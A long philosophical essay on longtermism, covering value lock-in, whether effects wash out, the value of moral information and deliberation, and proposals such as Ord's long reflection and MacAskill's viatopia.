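Human extinction looks like the clearest case, and Finnveden and colleagues use it as an example of lock-in. It is irreversible on any definition, and humans are irreplaceable in Sunstein's sense. But it locks in the absence of humans, not necessarily an empty universe. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if no other species on Earth did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. On those figures, and assuming the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it would otherwise seem.

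The United States Constitution is hard to amend but not permanent. MacAskill nevertheless thinks its framers may turn out to have shaped the distant future, if the United States is the first country to build superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then carry its liberal values forward. It would still be odd to date the lock-in to 1787, because even the best-informed observer at the time could hardly have been sure of this outcome. Most of the uncertainty would disappear only when AI systems began to enforce those values, so until then there is path dependence but not lock-in.

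A world dictator might reflect, and might even give up power. Judged by how hard it would be to undo, the dictatorship is easily reversible, since the dictator could end it with an order. MacAskill still counts it as persistently path-dependent, because it makes permanent rule more likely and reflection less likely. A dictator never has to answer an opponent's arguments, and people who seize such power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. How much is locked in depends on the odds that the dictator will reconsider. Whatever those odds are, everyone's options depend on the dictator's character, because nobody else can correct a mistake.

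The first owners of other star systems could still change their values, trade systems or give them away. But the outcome of trade depends on what each party starts with, so the first division could affect everything that followed. Later wars might erase that division if defence had no advantage over attack. Finnveden and colleagues describe another possibility, in which independent groups set off in different directions and nobody can ever again coordinate them all. That would preserve a variety of values but permanently rule out any choice that humanity could only make together.

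### Do effects wash out?

Many longtermists suspect that, extinction aside, the effects of what we do now will fade over very long periods. Some historical evidence supports this. According to a Global Priorities Institute summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, researchers found no remaining effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century after the bombing of cities in Japan and Vietnam. Thorstad finds few established examples of lasting effects from any cause. The bombing studies show that populations and economies recover, but they don't establish that values or political systems do.

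Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, assumes a 1 per cent chance that humanity nearly eliminates the danger of extinction and locks in good values within the next 10,000 years, followed by a risk of only 1 per cent per million years that something undoes this. The chance that the effect then lasts a billion years is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 0.004 per cent, before multiplying by the 1 per cent chance of achieving it at all.

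MacAskill replies that the causes of past upheaval may not continue. The result of the calculation depends on assuming a constant risk. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first million years and halved every million years after that, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about 98 per cent. Schwitzgebel doubts that the risk would fall so far, because a rigid system might fail to cope with an unforeseen danger, and because descendants as creative and intelligent as longtermists hope for are unlikely to let us bind them for ever. The first reason is hard to dismiss, but the second applies less well to descendants designed to agree with us.

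He also denies that we can tell which actions would turn out well after a billion years. To illustrate, he jokingly argues for nuclear war. If a war had a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity but made the survivors slightly more careful, cutting the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 to 14 per cent. This challenges MacAskill's requirement that effects be predictable. MacAskill responds that most people who make an exception for extinction also want to prevent a takeover by AI. Since the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own, these people must already believe they can tell which of two civilisations would be better.

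The case for keeping options open does not depend on effects that last a billion years. Schwitzgebel accepts that some present actions might have effects that are good or bad on balance after a thousand years. A mistake that lasted that long would be bad enough to justify some delay, though we could no longer count the astronomical stakes that make longtermists so patient.

### Hanson's doubts

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality doesn't lead to stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change, and software decays even though anyone can copy it. Bacteria, which scientists until recently thought were immortal, compete fiercely. Permanent values would therefore require a power that kept its values stable and took over the world. Hanson thinks the only route MacAskill offers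 is a single AI that very quickly outstrips everyone else, and Hanson considers this unlikely. Even if it happened, he expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a lock-in, but a lock-in lasting a billion years is enough for their argument. They also answer part of the argument about firms and software. Firms change partly because their members change, and few software owners try to preserve a program's original behaviour no matter what it takes. An institution that kept restarting its first AI would be trying to do that. It is uncertain whether this would work, and they concede that they can't rule out every source of drift. Lock-in might not require a single AI to dominate the world, since a coalition, a treaty or easily defended territory might be enough, and escape velocity allows a slow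 start.

Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. MacAskill wants civilisation to be able to restrain competition while people deliberate, but Hanson argues that the central power this requires, like the world authority in the previous section, could itself cause lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that society must lock in some institutions and ideas to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu add in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) that a tolerant society has to leave room for people who reject tolerance, and that those people may win. Persson and Savulescu accept that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for distant generations would be among them, because people favour themselves and those close to them. If they are right, the values most likely to become permanent are those of people with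 little interest in leaving later generations free to choose their own.

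## Whether deliberation finds better values

A civilisation could avoid every form of lock-in, deliberate for ten thousand years and still end up with worse aims than it has now. The second premise is that deliberation would instead improve its knowledge. A proof in decision theory seems to support this premise, but it concerns a simpler kind of learning.

### Free evidence

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use all her evidence about it. On the theory of probability he was attacking, the chance of a win given half the evidence is as correct as the chance given all of it. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967 by proving that a person who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds a neglected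 forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

Suppose she must pick one of several acts *Aⱼ* without knowing which hypothesis *Hᵢ* is true, and let *uᵢⱼ* be the value of the act if that hypothesis holds. An experiment could give any of several results *Eₖ*. If she chooses without looking, her expected value is

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(*Hᵢ*) P(*Eₖ* | *Hᵢ*) *uᵢⱼ*.

If she looks first, it is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*Hᵢ*) P(*Eₖ* | *Hᵢ*) *uᵢⱼ*.

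As with Arrow and Fisher's planner, the second value is never smaller than the first, and it is larger unless the same act would be best whatever she saw.

Good's proof assumes that the information is free, that getting it does not change the value of the acts, and that the agent will then revise her beliefs correctly and act on them. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz shows that free information can still be unwelcome. Somebody choosing between a crime novel and a biography would be foolish to find out first who the murderer is, because that would spoil the novel. In another case, a psychologist who predicts people very well has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick unaided. Someone then offers you a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability. If you leave the note unread, you can count on the dollar, but if you read it, you will follow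 it and can expect only 90 cents on average.

Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites a 1971 result of this kind by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. For instance, people who don't know which of them will fall ill can insure one another, but a perfect forecast would end the arrangement. Similarly, groups that don't yet know whose values will prevail might agree to share power, then lose interest once they find out.

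Even where it holds, Good's theorem covers only learning about the world. It assumes that the person already knows how much she values each outcome, and a morally uncertain civilisation does not know this.

### Refining one's own values

London and Mohseni extend the theorem to this second kind of ignorance. They begin with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. The arborist's and baker's interests seem opposed until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the zest. "Divide the orange" is a coarse description that covers several different acts, one of which gives the arborist the seeds and the baker the zest.

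For a single person, the theorem works as follows. Let *A* be the act she now likes best and *U*(*A*) its value to her. By thinking harder she can split it into two more specific versions, which she will then value at *u*₁ and *u*₂. If she simply did *A*, she would end up with the first version with probability *q* and otherwise with the second. London and Mohseni impose two main conditions. One, which they call the refinement reflection principle, is that her present valuation equals the average she expects to arrive at by thinking:

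*U*(*A*) = E[*q* *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂].

So she does not already expect *A* to look better or worse on reflection. The other condition is that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. The larger of two different numbers always exceeds a weighted average of them, so

E[max{*u*₁, *u*₂}] > *U*(*A*).

Suppose plan A in the two-blueprint example, which is worth 64 on present evidence, could take a centralised or a federal form. The civilisation expects to find that one form is worth 74 and the other 54, but can't yet tell which. If it adopted the plan now and was equally likely to end up with either form, it would get 64 on average. If it first worked out which form was better, it could choose that one and get 74.

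Because reflection takes time, London and Mohseni also work out when to stop. If the time spent on each round is worth the same amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, one should continue as long as the next round's expected gain exceeds the value of the time it takes. With gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and time worth 3 per round, that means two rounds and a net gain of 6. On these assumptions reflection should end at some point, even though one would always learn something from another round.

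The theorem measures success by the values a person holds after reflecting, and its conditions do not require those values to be more accurate than her earlier ones. Suppose both forms of plan A are really worth 64, and reflection merely produces a random enthusiasm for one and a distaste for the other, so that she rates them 74 and 54. Both conditions still hold, so she gains 10 by the theorem's measure. Someone who thinks that value depends on our attitudes might accept this gain as real, but a moral realist could not. The theorem therefore gives people who already trust their later judgement a reason to reflect, but it does not show whether that trust is justified.

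London and Mohseni also restrict their claim to cases where people specify more precisely what they already care about, and exclude experiences that transform their preferences. Some moral progress fits this description. Abolitionists could appeal to ideals of liberty and Christian charity that many slaveholders also professed. But a civilisation's basic concerns might change altogether over many centuries, and the theorem does not cover such a change.

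### Putting a price on moral information

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss moral learning more directly. They define "moral information" as anything, whether an argument or an experience, that ought to change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim. They measure its value as economists measure the value of other information, by its expected effect on a decision.

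Their main example is a foundation with 10 million dollars to give away. It could prevent malaria, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life at 100 dollars each, or campaign for cage-free eggs, which would spare each of 380 million hens a year in a cage. The foundation's leader is 99 per cent sure that sparing the hens would have no moral value. She gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that sparing one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, in which case the campaign would be worth 3.8 million such years. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 healthy human years, less than the 100,000 from malaria prevention, so she should fund malaria prevention.

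Suppose she could find out for certain how much the hens matter. There is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch to the campaign and gain 3.7 million years, so the knowledge is worth 37,000 years, or 3.7 million dollars. That is over a quarter of what she would then spend in total. Few foundations spend nearly this much on deciding which moral view to act on.

Moral questions can rarely be settled with certainty, so MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also ask what she should pay to learn which side the philosophical arguments support. If the arguments point the right way 90 per cent of the time, a finding in the hens' favour would raise her confidence that they matter from 1 to about 8 per cent. That is enough to change her decision, and it makes the inquiry worth about 2.3 million dollars. At 75 per cent reliability the inquiry is worth only about 300,000 dollars, and below roughly 73 per cent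 it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever the result.

The value of moral inquiry therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest estimating it from how often people who study ethics change their minds and how much those changes affect their decisions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that frequent changes of mind might be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. They reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, and that anyone who studies moral philosophy meets more arguments than they otherwise would. Their reply is reasonable, but we can't tell from a record of changed minds whether someone is learning or just has unstable opinions.

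Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds a further difficulty in the method itself. He imagines Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or stake it on a fair coin toss that will get her either a mug worth 96 or nothing. Standard expected value favours the bet by 48 to 32. But some philosophers think it rational to be more cautious. One such theory squares the probability of doing better, so the bet is worth only a quarter of 96, or 24, and under that theory she should keep the sticker. Rita thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct, and an infallible oracle offers to tell her which one is.

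Oddly, asking is not her best option under either theory. After asking, she will bet if the oracle endorses the standard theory and keep the sticker if it endorses the cautious one. Under the standard theory, this policy is worth 40, less than the 48 for betting straight away. Under the cautious theory it is worth 22, the least of her three options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend averaging an option's value across the theories one finds credible, and here the average for asking is 31, compared with 36 for betting.

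Russell repairs the rule by having each theory judge only the situation in which it is correct, since there is no point in following its advice where it is false. Asking the oracle is then worth the average of 48 and 32, which is 40, and beats betting. But the repair also means that anyone who always welcomes answers to questions of this kind, and who thinks that caution about risk might be rational, must sometimes refuse free information about ordinary facts. No general principle can therefore guarantee that both kinds of learning are always worthwhile. The foundation's calculation still holds, because the views its leader is weighing disagree about hens and not about risk. But a civilisation deciding whether to gamble its whole future might well be unsure about risk too.

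### How narrow the target is

These calculations concern one person choosing between a few options. A civilisation has far more options, and many people would have to agree on one, or at least tolerate it. In MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse compare the task to sailing to an uninhabited island, where success depends on how big the island is, how well the crew can navigate and whether everybody has to arrive in the same boat.

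In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that few of the futures we might reach would be "eutopias". They define a best feasible future as what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities, and a eutopia as any future at least 90 per cent as good. Most people imagine utopia as something like present society with its worst faults removed and plenty of everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that such a world could fall far short of the best, because a future civilisation will have to get many separate things right, and failing badly at one could forfeit most of the value. If the value of a future is the product of ten factors, a society that scores 90 per cent on each achieves only 35 per cent of the maximum, and a society with nine perfect scores and one score of 10 per cent achieves only 10 per cent.

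Whether this is the right picture depends on one's moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "easygoing" if, on it, a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best, and "fussy" otherwise. Someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, without limit, has a fussy view, because any future that used most of the available resources for something less valuable would lose most of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that most plausible views on which value has an upper limit are fussy too. They see little reason to think people would become more easygoing after further reflection. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10 per cent as good as it could be.

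Even if very few possible futures are close to the best, people might reach one by discovering what is best and trying to bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to building aircraft. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers tried to make them. According to the summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, decision-makers would have to avoid every major moral mistake, want to promote good outcomes and be able to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that this is unlikely to happen by default.

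People already agree about a good deal, but much of this agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and peace. A monk and a hedonist can both support a malaria programme, but they would agree on much less if technology gave each of them the power to remake a galaxy. The effect of deliberation also depends on people's motives. Someone who wants to do what is right, whatever that is, will change course when she learns that she was mistaken. But many people want particular things that they also happen to think good, such as the success of their nation or the survival of their religion, and might go on wanting them even after learning that they were mistaken.

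If only some people end up with the right values, they might still achieve much of what they want by trading with everyone else. In London and Mohseni's model of bargaining, both sides gain on average from finding out what they are really dividing, and gain most when their priorities are opposite. In their example of dividing an orange, the arborist and the baker each get twice what an even split would have given them. A group that cared only about preserving Earth's wildlife could make a similar bargain with one that cared only about settling distant stars. But the model assumes that neither side sets out to hurt the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill count threats among the main obstacles to a good compromise, since a group could demand concessions in return for not creating something that others find abhorrent.

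Even if they are right that society will probably not reach a near-best future however long it thinks, deliberation could still be worth a great deal, because the second premise requires improvement on average, not convergence. If deliberation raised the chance of reaching a near-best future from 2 to 6 per cent, and every other future were worth very little by comparison, it would triple the expected value of the future while still failing 94 times out of 100.

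Failing to reach the best possible future need not be a disaster either. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future with a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value as barren. The present world with all its suffering removed might be worth no more than that. Someone content with such a world has less to gain from long deliberation than someone with fussier values, and more reason to resent any delay in removing the suffering.

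### What a better answer would be

Judging whether deliberation improves a civilisation's values requires a standard for comparing earlier and later values. For a moral realist, that standard is the moral truth, which does not depend on what anybody thinks. But this truth might be hard to find, and realism does not guarantee that persuasive arguments bring people closer to it. Anti-realists deny that such a truth exists, but MacAskill thinks they can still take part in the debate by replacing "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

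In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that what we ought to value depends on what an idealised version of us would value, but he points out that there are many ways to idealise a person. One version of you might study philosophy alone for a thousand years, another might live a hundred different lives, and a third might spend the time arguing with people who disagree. They might finish with different values, and each might think the others had gone astray. You would have to rely on your present attitudes to decide which of them to listen to, and those attitudes are what you were hoping to improve. Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person may have to choose what to stand for, because there is nothing further to discover.

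This weakens the second premise for anti-realists without refuting it. Many of the idealised versions might agree that slavery is wrong or that torturing animals for fun is bad, and then it would not matter which one we consulted. The premise is weaker on questions where they disagree, such as how many people there should be. If half of all reasonable procedures led to plan A and half to plan B, a civilisation that ran one procedure for ten thousand years would get a definite answer, but that answer would depend on which procedure it had chosen. An anti-realist who wants to keep options open on such questions has to explain why the chosen procedure has authority over the people living under its results. She might reply that she values deciding in an informed and unhurried way for its own sake, but reflection could change that value too.

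### When real people deliberate

Experiments show some of what deliberation does to opinions, at least in the short run. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues held an event called America in One Room, which brought more than 500 randomly selected registered voters from across the United States to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. The participants received balanced briefing papers on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the issues in small, politically mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same survey questions without taking part.

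Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to like each other better. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A follow-up about a year later found that the participants voted differently from the control group, which Fishkin and his colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

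An earlier experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled 63 people in small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After talking, the liberals had become more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became much less varied, even when members gave them anonymously.

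The two experiments differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference caused the contrast in results. Most obviously, people in Dallas met opponents, while those in Colorado mostly heard arguments for what they already believed. The Dallas meeting also had moderators and prepared materials, and its groups were not asked to agree on anything, whereas the Colorado groups tried to reach a joint verdict. If these features matter as much as they seem to, "more deliberation" is too vague a recommendation, because a civilisation split into like-minded communities could deliberate for centuries and only grow further apart.

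Later trials have been larger. In 2021 Fishkin's group repeated the exercise online with nearly a thousand Americans, this time on climate and energy. But opinions can become less polarised without becoming more accurate, since two parties can meet in the middle on a shared mistake. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues put such questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower, to 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. The participants answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

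These results are good evidence that discussion can help people combine what they know about facts. Nobody can run the same test on moral questions, because there are no agreed answers to check against. All these studies also lasted only hours or days, and the participants shared a language, a period of history and much of a culture. Reflection over centuries would involve people not yet born, who would inherit some of their predecessors' conclusions as assumptions. A civilisation can therefore use the experiments to decide how to arrange a discussion, but not to predict where a thousand years of discussion would lead.

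### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni's *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) challenges the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that people can assign probabilities to what might happen if they wait. The series of essays asks whether people who want to do good impartially, over the whole future, can tell which actions would achieve it. We are uncertain about the outcomes we can imagine, and there are many others we have never thought of. Somebody in 1600 could not have given a probability to nuclear winter, because they lacked the ideas to describe it. DiGiovanni argues that this ignorance should leave us with wide ranges of probabilities rather than precise figures. An action is then better in expectation only if it is better across the whole range, and almost no action meets that condition over the very long run.

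Gathering knowledge and keeping options open may face the same problem. Suppose the civilisation with two blueprints can say only that a long inquiry would be right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, and that waiting for it would lose 5. Waiting then leaves the civilisation anywhere from 5 worse off to 22 better off, depending on the figure. If no figure in the range has a better claim than the others, the civilisation can't say whether waiting is better or worse. Good's theorem doesn't help, because it assumes precise probabilities. London and Mohseni list imprecise probabilities among the cases in which the theorem fails, so even free evidence could be unwelcome in such cases.

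One reply is that people have to act, so they should settle on a best guess anyway. A rough figure of 70 per cent would imply that waiting gains 4. DiGiovanni considers such guesses arbitrary when a slightly different and equally reasonable figure would reverse the conclusion. A second reply is that effects nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out. That would follow if we had matching reasons to expect good and bad effects, but having no idea what the effects are is different from having balanced evidence about them.

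London and Mohseni's framework suggests a third reply. It lets a person include among her options a catch-all for every act she has not yet thought of, and refine it as new ideas occur to her. Unawareness is then a reason to wait, because a civilisation that has considered only plans A and B may later discover a better plan C. But the civilisation still has to give the catch-all a value before it knows what the catch-all contains, and DiGiovanni objects that it has no good basis for choosing one. Waiting might lead to plan C, or to a new weapon that nobody today could describe.

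The objection counts equally against haste, since no one could say that choosing now is better for the distant future either. But the losses from delay fall largely on people alive today or soon to be born, and can often be estimated, whereas the benefits of better values may lie centuries away. If the distant effects cannot be judged, the decision has to rest on the nearer ones, and an advocate of delay would need to show that the benefits of deliberation outweigh the losses within a period that people can foresee.

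## The long reflection and viatopia

Even if deliberation would improve a civilisation's aims, someone has to arrange it and keep it going for a very long time, among people who may not want to wait. The best-known proposal is the long reflection, which is central to Ord's *The Precipice*.

### The original proposal

Ord divides humanity's path into three stages. Humanity would first reach existential security, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then reflect on which future is best, and only after that start to realise its potential, for instance by settling the galaxy.

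Safety comes first because reflection takes time. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have roughly one chance in 80 million of surviving ten thousand years. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to cut the risk to about 0.1 per cent a century.

In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending ten thousand years working out what is valuable. They would know far more than we do but would avoid committing to any moral theory, or even to one method of moral inquiry. In the meantime they would pursue things that are good on almost any view, such as empathy, cooperation and a better understanding of the world. If they never fully agreed, one part of civilisation could devote itself to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss.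 The Global Priorities Institute was more tentative, asking in its research agenda whether humanity is ever likely to be in a situation that warrants such a period and, if so, how to bring it about.

Estimates of how long the long reflection should last range from centuries or more in Ord's book, to perhaps tens of thousands of years in the Institute's agenda, to perhaps a million years in MacAskill's 2018 interview with Lucas Perry. MacAskill compares the reflection to the time someone should spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, ten thousand years correspond to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years to about a month.

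Ord has since explained what he had in mind in comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. He would ideally like the long reflection to last thousands of years, and at most millions, because after that humanity would start losing an appreciable share of its future. He would postpone only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People could go ahead with each one once they were confident that the risk was low, had found a safer version or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. Ordinary life, politics and most invention would continue, and so would science, because people need to know what is physically possible before they can decide what to aim for.

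He doesn't want a formal procedure either. In his view, moral progress over the past three thousand years has come from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and the long reflection would let that process continue. He worries that an official method might get stuck in a mistake.

Ord meant the reflection to happen before anyone built superintelligence, with help from narrower tools such as theorem-proving programs. He thinks MacAskill meant the same. But MacAskill told Perry that AI systems might supply arguments and create new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgement. MacAskill has since suggested that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection need not take very long in calendar time.

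Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, considers an extreme version of this idea. By one estimate, all human thinking to date amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. Stocker replies that people might make their irreversible mistakes while building the machine. He also doubts that moral philosophy is mainly a matter of computation. Thucydides, for example, hoped that his history would last for all time, but he could not have written it without living through a particular war.

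### Viatopia as the wider goal

MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an annotated version of his essay on viatopia. He compares a viatopia to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before she knows what she wants to do with her life. He wants to give society an overall direction, which piecemeal reformers do not, but without fixing its destination as utopians do.

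His notes define a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If the best feasible future is worth 100, a society with a 50 per cent chance of reaching it and a 50 per cent chance of a future worth nothing would just qualify. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −100 would not, because its expected value is only 20. A viatopia must therefore be good at avoiding terrible futures as well as at reaching excellent ones.

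This definition is looser in one respect than "on track for a near-best future". A society certain to end up with a future worth 50 would qualify, although MacAskill and Moorhouse reserve "eutopia" for futures worth at least 90. The standard is still demanding. MacAskill expects humanity, if it survives, to achieve less than 10 per cent of what it could, so he can hardly think present society meets it.

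MacAskill describes what a viatopia would need by borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological ability, the capacity to avoid war and other destructive competition, the capacity to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

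These goods would make a society capable, but it would also need to make good decisions about its future. For that, MacAskill wants a wide range of futures to remain possible, and people to be able and willing to reflect on their values. He also wants better arguments to win out over time in public deliberation, decision-making to help people achieve what they value, and the whole arrangement to be hard to overturn. He presents both lists as provisional.

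The goods can conflict. Technological ability can produce new weapons as well as new medicines, so a society may have to give up some of it to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Not everyone wants all of the goods, either. Someone who thinks industrial society is a mistake will not regard material abundance as a neutral starting point.

A commenter on the forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* asks when viatopians and piecemeal reformers would act differently, since reformers want most of the same goods. MacAskill's essay offers one case, the choice between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security first. He thinks a reformer who looks only at urgent problems has no good way to decide, and may take the quick benefit at the expense of the long term. The case is important, but we can't judge from one example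 how much practical guidance the concept gives.

MacAskill promised further essays on what viatopia might look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists no later piece dated up to the end of April 2026 with "viatopia" in its title, but two from late January discuss institutions that a viatopia might need. One proposes a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, and the other, written with Rose Hadshar, is about artificial general intelligence and world government. In a February interview with Wiblin, MacAskill still regarded the distribution of power and the timing of major decisions as key questions for viatopia.

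### Other ways to reflect

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed having a machine do the reflecting. A superintelligent system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that agreed, which he called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This approach would avoid the difficulty of keeping billions of people patient for thousands of years.

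But it would also make the choice of reflection procedure irreversible. As Carlsmith argued, different ways of idealising people may lead to different values, and the designers would have to choose between them before switching the system on. If they chose badly, people might be unable to recognise the error, because the system would understand its reasons far better than they could. MacAskill told Perry that it would be reckless to instruct a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it, though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to find.

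The AI researcher Nate Soares is more hopeful about such indirect methods. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he argues that a small group may have to use advanced AI to protect the world, but should then hand the future over to a sound process instead of imposing its own values. He would keep the reflection short if that were enough. He also guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would give almost the same result as extrapolating everyone's, because his idealised self would probably choose to consult everyone. Even if this is true of Soares, it might not be true of whoever controls the first such system. MacAskill thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong moral view even after reflecting.

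Other designs rely on variety. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines that anyone can create a world, and that its inhabitants can leave for another or create their own. Only worlds that people want to stay in would last. For the real world, he proposes a framework in which communities can be as strict as they like with their own members, provided that members can leave and no community imposes its way of life on another. MacAskill's version, in *What We Owe the Future*, is a "morally exploratory world", in which he hopes free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time.

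This method would provide evidence that argument alone can't, because people could see what life is like under different values. However, people often move for money or safety, so the societies that grow fastest may simply be the richest. Animals, people not yet born and others who cannot move have no influence. Nozick's framework also gives a central authority a smaller job but still needs one to stop communities from conquering each other or holding their members captive.

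The same commenter who asked about piecemeal reform suggested that markets could be a viatopia, if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Another commenter objected that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which could still be true if one person owned nearly everything. The first commenter agreed that redistribution was also essential.

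Dai thinks all such plans underestimate how flawed people are. In his view, humans are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise it. They compete for status, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. The term "long reflection" suggests that people mainly need more time to think, so he proposes a "long self-correction", in which humanity would try to repair these faults before building superintelligence or anything else as powerful. Ord accepts most of the diagnosis and regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, though he is unsure what it would mean to call humans bad at philosophy.

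Dai hopes the correction might succeed because people have already made progress over a very long time, for reasons he finds mysterious. If nobody knows what caused the progress, it is hard to know which conditions to preserve. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether gains such as the abolition of slavery might have been lucky, in which case a thousand years of reflection could reverse them. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe.

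Technology may be one of those forces. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that machines made it easier for rich people to do without slaves. If so, a society that held back invention might also slow its moral progress. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a similar concern, that limits on physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This objection is stronger against a society that only debates than against Ord's version, which would restrict only a few technologies.

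### Whether it needs a world government

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that irreversible change is too common for anyone to prevent it without controlling almost everything. Within a few decades, many people's small choices in the same direction add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would therefore take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent a few exceptional events, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson also expects people to grow used to a static world and come to admire it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going for ever.

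Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection was over. This answers the charge that the long reflection would stop all change, but not Hanson's point about gradual change. Languages would still die out, religions would rise and fall, and habits would spread that no one could later reverse. Advocates of the long reflection therefore have to accept much irreversible change while it lasts. That seems tolerable if the changes leave later generations free to decide the largest questions, such as what to do with the rest of the galaxy. But values could drift a long way in the meantime without anyone choosing the direction.

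Even a short list of forbidden acts needs enforcement. If one company could build superintelligence in secret, some authority would need the power to inspect every large computing centre in the world. MacAskill acknowledges this lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future*, and it reappears in his conditions for viatopia, which include both a wide range of possible futures and structures that people can't easily overturn.

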